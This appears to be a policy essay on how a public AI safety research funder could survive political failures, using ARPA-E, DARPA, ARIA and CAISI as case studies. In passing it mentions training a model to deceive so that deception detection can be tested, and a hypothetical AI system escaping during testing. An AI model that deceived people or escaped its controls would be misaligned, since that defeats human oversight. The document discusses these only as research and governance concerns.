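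Some AI safety research projects would sound just as bad in one sentence. For example, a public funder might pay a laboratory to train a model to deceive people so that other researchers can test ways of detecting deception. The research is sensible, but a legislator could truthfully tell reporters that taxpayers are paying to build a lying machine. The comparison with 2003 is only an analogy, and a funder cannot know in advance which project will cause an outcry.

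### Laws and budget rules

A law that expects failure is worth having, mainly because it discourages caution. ARPA-E's critics in 2012 could accuse it of playing safe because Congress had told it to take on high-risk problems. But Looney notes that DARPA also had a mandate to back risky projects, and that did not help it in 2003. A law for an AI safety funder should therefore specify which failures it covers. It could protect staff whose research finds nothing or whose method fails in a test, and exclude accidents caused by ignoring safety rules. Without that distinction, a funder might claim that an AI system's escape during testing was the kind of failure Parliament had approved.

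Money that stays available until the agency spends it is the best-supported protection on the list. It helped ARPA-E recover the money that the Energy Department withheld in 2017. The same accounting rule would help an AI safety funder, since it doesn't depend on the agency's field.

ARIA has a weaker arrangement. Parliament approves a spending limit for it each year, and in 2025/26 it spent £152.3 million of a possible £183.9 million. ARIA does not try to spend up to the limit, because it adjusts funding as projects succeed or fail. But it lists underspending as a risk, since that can affect budgets elsewhere in government. By March 2026 it had research agreements worth £514.1 million, nearly three times that year's limit. It had already paid part of this sum and needs future budgets to cover the rest. ARPA-E avoids relying on future budgets by funding each project in full at the start.

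Rigid yearly budgets would be especially awkward in AI. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that rules preventing research projects from bringing spending forward had left £18 million unspent at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main research funder, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. By contrast, ARIA could quickly redirect the money from its abandoned Safeguarded AI competition. But a visible reserve of flexible money attracts people looking for savings, as ARPA-E's did in 2017.

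Funders should also be able to keep the money they save by ending a project. If that money returns to the treasury, program directors lose part of their budget when they stop a weak project, so they have a reason to let it continue.

Limits on withholding money have a mixed record. GAO ruled against the Energy Department in 2017 and again in 2025, and Congress's FY2026 instruction against cancelling awards over changed priorities is not binding. A binding version would protect an AI safety funder's researchers better, but it would be hard to write because the same reason for cancelling can be valid or a pretext. ARIA had a good reason to drop its competition, but an administration that disliked the research could also claim that "AI has overtaken this project". One answer is to let the funder's own staff decide which projects to cancel and require them to publish their reasons. This assumes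 that the staff are independent, and a government that appoints the funder's head could get around it.

### Champions, and the danger of praise

Support in both parties helped ARPA-E when the White House wanted to close it, although the Senate's rules may have mattered as much as Lamar Alexander's backing. Such backing did not save DARPA's prediction market in 2003. Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House, and according to RCR Wireless, the House had funded the market in its version of the defence budget. Yet Senator Warner, who was well placed to defend the project, announced its end. Politicians who value an agency may still give up one of its projects to protect the rest, and that may be the right choice for the agency.

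A funder could reduce this risk by briefing the committee members who control its money before it starts work that is easy to misdescribe. This would take little effort, but there is no evidence that it would have worked in 2003. CAISI's main supporters in Congress are on the House science committee, which can write the centre into law but does not set its budget, so CAISI would also need supporters among the appropriators. In Britain the government proposes spending and Parliament almost always approves it, so a funder there mainly needs the support of the Treasury and of the party likely to govern next. Support from both parties is possible, since one party created ARIA and the other expanded it.

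Political champions become a liability when they attach themselves to one grantee. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that Solyndra suited the loan office's purpose of backing risky energy projects. It blames the harm on the Obama administration's use of the company as proof that its policy worked, which turned the failure into a political weapon and left the politicians in charge afraid of another. This explanation fits Solyndra well, but one case cannot separate the effect of the praise from that of a half-billion-dollar loss. Vice President Biden and Energy Secretary Chu also publicly named 11 ARPA-E companies in 2011, and no scandal of that size followed.

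An AI safety funder should announce programmes and the number of approaches in each, and avoid photographing ministers with individual laboratories. Politicians may resist, because a named laboratory makes a better story than a list of 60 grants. They also need some credit if they are to defend the funder later, so banning all publicity would be a mistake.

### Small awards, kept apart from other business

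ARPA-E's small awards limited the cost of any single failure, and its separation from the loan office let it answer questions about Solyndra easily. A small budget protects a funder when critics object to the spending, but it does very little when they think the project is immoral, as they did with the Policy Analysis Market, which had cost about a quarter as much as an average ARPA-E award.

ARIA could become less separate from loans, because its Act allows it to lend money and invest in companies. In a report on UKRI, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee urged the government to take more stakes in businesses it has supported with grants (*UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race*). Shares would let taxpayers profit from successes, which ARPA-E's grants do not, but they would suit an AI safety funder badly because its researchers might need to criticise the products of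 a company it partly owned.

For AI safety, the equivalent of a loan to a factory is an official assurance that a system is safe. If one body both funds research and tests companies' models, as the UK AI Security Institute does, a serious problem that its testers miss could discredit its grants too. Splitting the work would limit the damage, but researchers would lose some of the knowledge that testers gain from working with the newest models. The argument for a split rests on an analogy with Solyndra and ARPA-E, and that loss is a good reason to keep funding and testing together until there is better evidence.

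### Evaluation and openness about failure

Regular outside evaluation gave ARPA-E's defenders facts but did not win over its opponents. House appropriators voted to close the agency in the same year as the first favourable National Academies review, and the second came out while the White House was seeking a deep cut. The administration did not oppose such agencies in principle. In *Science*, a July 2026 report to the president, White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) praised ARPA-style agencies for letting individual managers make "bold bets".

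A fixed schedule for outside evaluations still matters, because without one a funder's first evaluation is likely to follow a scandal, when the evaluators will be looking for someone to blame. The Comptroller and Auditor General regularly audits ARIA's accounts, but these audits don't assess whether its research was worth paying for.

An AI safety funder could also design its evaluation better than ARPA-E did. Kratsios recommends that science agencies set up units to run controlled experiments on how the agencies choose grants. If reviewers rate 40 proposals about equally and the funder can afford 20, it could pick them by lottery and later compare the two halves fairly, which nobody has been able to do for ARPA-E's winners and rejected applicants. The comparison would need a good measure of success, such as how many of each half's safety methods survive attempts by independent teams to break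 them.

There is less evidence that publishing failures builds political support. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Don’t Let Fear of Failure Stifle American Energy Innovation* recommended that a newer Energy Department office explain its terminations openly and divide risky projects into stages, and predicted that this would build support in both parties. MPs reacted well when Gur told them about ARIA's two closed projects, but the hearing was friendly and the sums were small. ARPA-E has survived while publishing little about its failures.

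A better argument for accepting visible failures is their scientific value. A researcher who learns that a method for controlling AI has failed can avoid repeating it, and a company that was about to rely on it can decide not to. The funder could announce a failure at once, but it would have to withhold some details until companies had fixed the weakness, because a description of how a safeguard broke could help someone break it again.

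### Three objections

Tolerance of failure can shelter waste, because a funder can excuse any bad outcome as the result of ambition. In 2026 the Public Accounts Committee reported that British government departments had written off about £6.6 billion in a year. It called the cancellation of projects after large sums had gone into them "particularly egregious", according to Eastern Eye's *£6.6bn lost to cancelled UK government projects as watchdog warns over ‘complacency’*. The National Audit Office described an upgrade to a research aircraft that had spent £46 million of its £49 million budget before the aircraft left service, a loss that should not be confused with a failed experiment.

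A funder can defend its failures by predicting how many to expect. Suppose it announces that it expects 20 of its 60 projects to produce a method that survives independent testing. If 17 do, nobody should be alarmed, because a result that low or lower would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. If only 12 do, the chance is about 2 percent, and the funder should have to explain what went wrong. These figures assume that projects succeed or fail independently, but projects that share an approach could easily fail together, so a cluster of failures is weaker evidence against the funder than it looks. ARIA has named "portfolio management too passive" as one of its three top strategic risks, which suggests that its managers take that risk seriously.

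Secrecy is harder to defend. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from most British public bodies. The government argued that such requests were not the "right way to provide scrutiny" of an agency with so few staff. A peer replied that the exemption would "engender mistrust" (Research Professional News, *Peer says exempting Aria from FOI rules engenders mistrust*, 2021). Other critics warned that it could hide corruption and waste, and openDemocracy pointed out that DARPA, the US agency ARIA is modelled on, has to answer such requests.

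The government's argument for exempting ARIA from freedom of information law has weakened as the agency has grown to 86 staff and a budget in the hundreds of millions. Gur assured MPs that the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret", and ARIA publishes its programme plans and asks for comments on them. The Lords heard in July 2025 that it also answers requests under separate rules on environmental information and publishes the replies. But outsiders can rely on a legal right more than on an agency's goodwill. An AI safety funder needs to keep some things confidential, and a narrow exemption could cover these, including security flaws and companies' trade secrets. When DARPA said nothing about its project in 2003, the only account came from its critics.

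Whether to accept backing from AI companies is the hardest choice. The companies can provide money and access to models, and they may help persuade legislators who doubt government scientists. They have links with both ARIA and the Alignment Project. Google DeepMind is an unpaid partner of ARIA, DeepMind's chief executive advises the agency, and an executive of another Alphabet company sits on ARIA's board. ARIA requires board members to declare their interests and publishes the declarations.

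Ties to companies could fail a funder after a visible failure. If a publicly funded safety method breaks and the funder's corporate sponsors defend it, the public will reasonably wonder whether they are defending their own products. Ties to a company can also make political enemies, as CAISI found when its new head came from Anthropic. A funder could reduce the suspicion by pooling contributions from several competing companies, capping each one's share and keeping all of them out of the choice of grants. Some suspicion would remain, since the companies would still be paying for research on themselves. The funder should be able to survive if every company left, so its basic budget should not include their money.

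### Who would keep defending AI safety funding?

Universities, scientific societies and business leaders supported ARPA-E but could not prevent the cut in 2026. An AI safety funder would start with fewer supporters. Researchers who receive grants will lobby for more funding, but the Alignment Project has only 60 such researchers, and legislators expect grantees to defend their grants.

Worried voters are a much larger group. Concern about accidents at AI companies has already brought extra money in Britain, but that concern depends on the news and could fade after several quiet years. Voters might also turn against the funder if it is responsible for the next accident.

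The people who have to decide whether to trust an AI system would probably be more dependable backers. They include grid operators, banks, hospitals and government departments that want to use AI. They will take some of the blame if it fails, and they would notice if the research stopped. DARPA's main customer, the military, has supported the agency for decades, and the one project in 2003 that no agency was eager to use ended overnight. These are only two cases, and neither involves AI, but they fit Majumdar's view that ARPA-E's lack of a guaranteed buyer was a weakness.

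Such users would want help with the systems they have now. They would have much less interest in research on controlling AI systems more capable than any in use, though that research is why many people want a public AI safety funder. Safeguarded AI has already moved towards cybersecurity, where users are easier to find. The longer-term research would have few users to defend it when money is short, so a legislature that wanted it to continue would have to reserve part of the budget for it by law.
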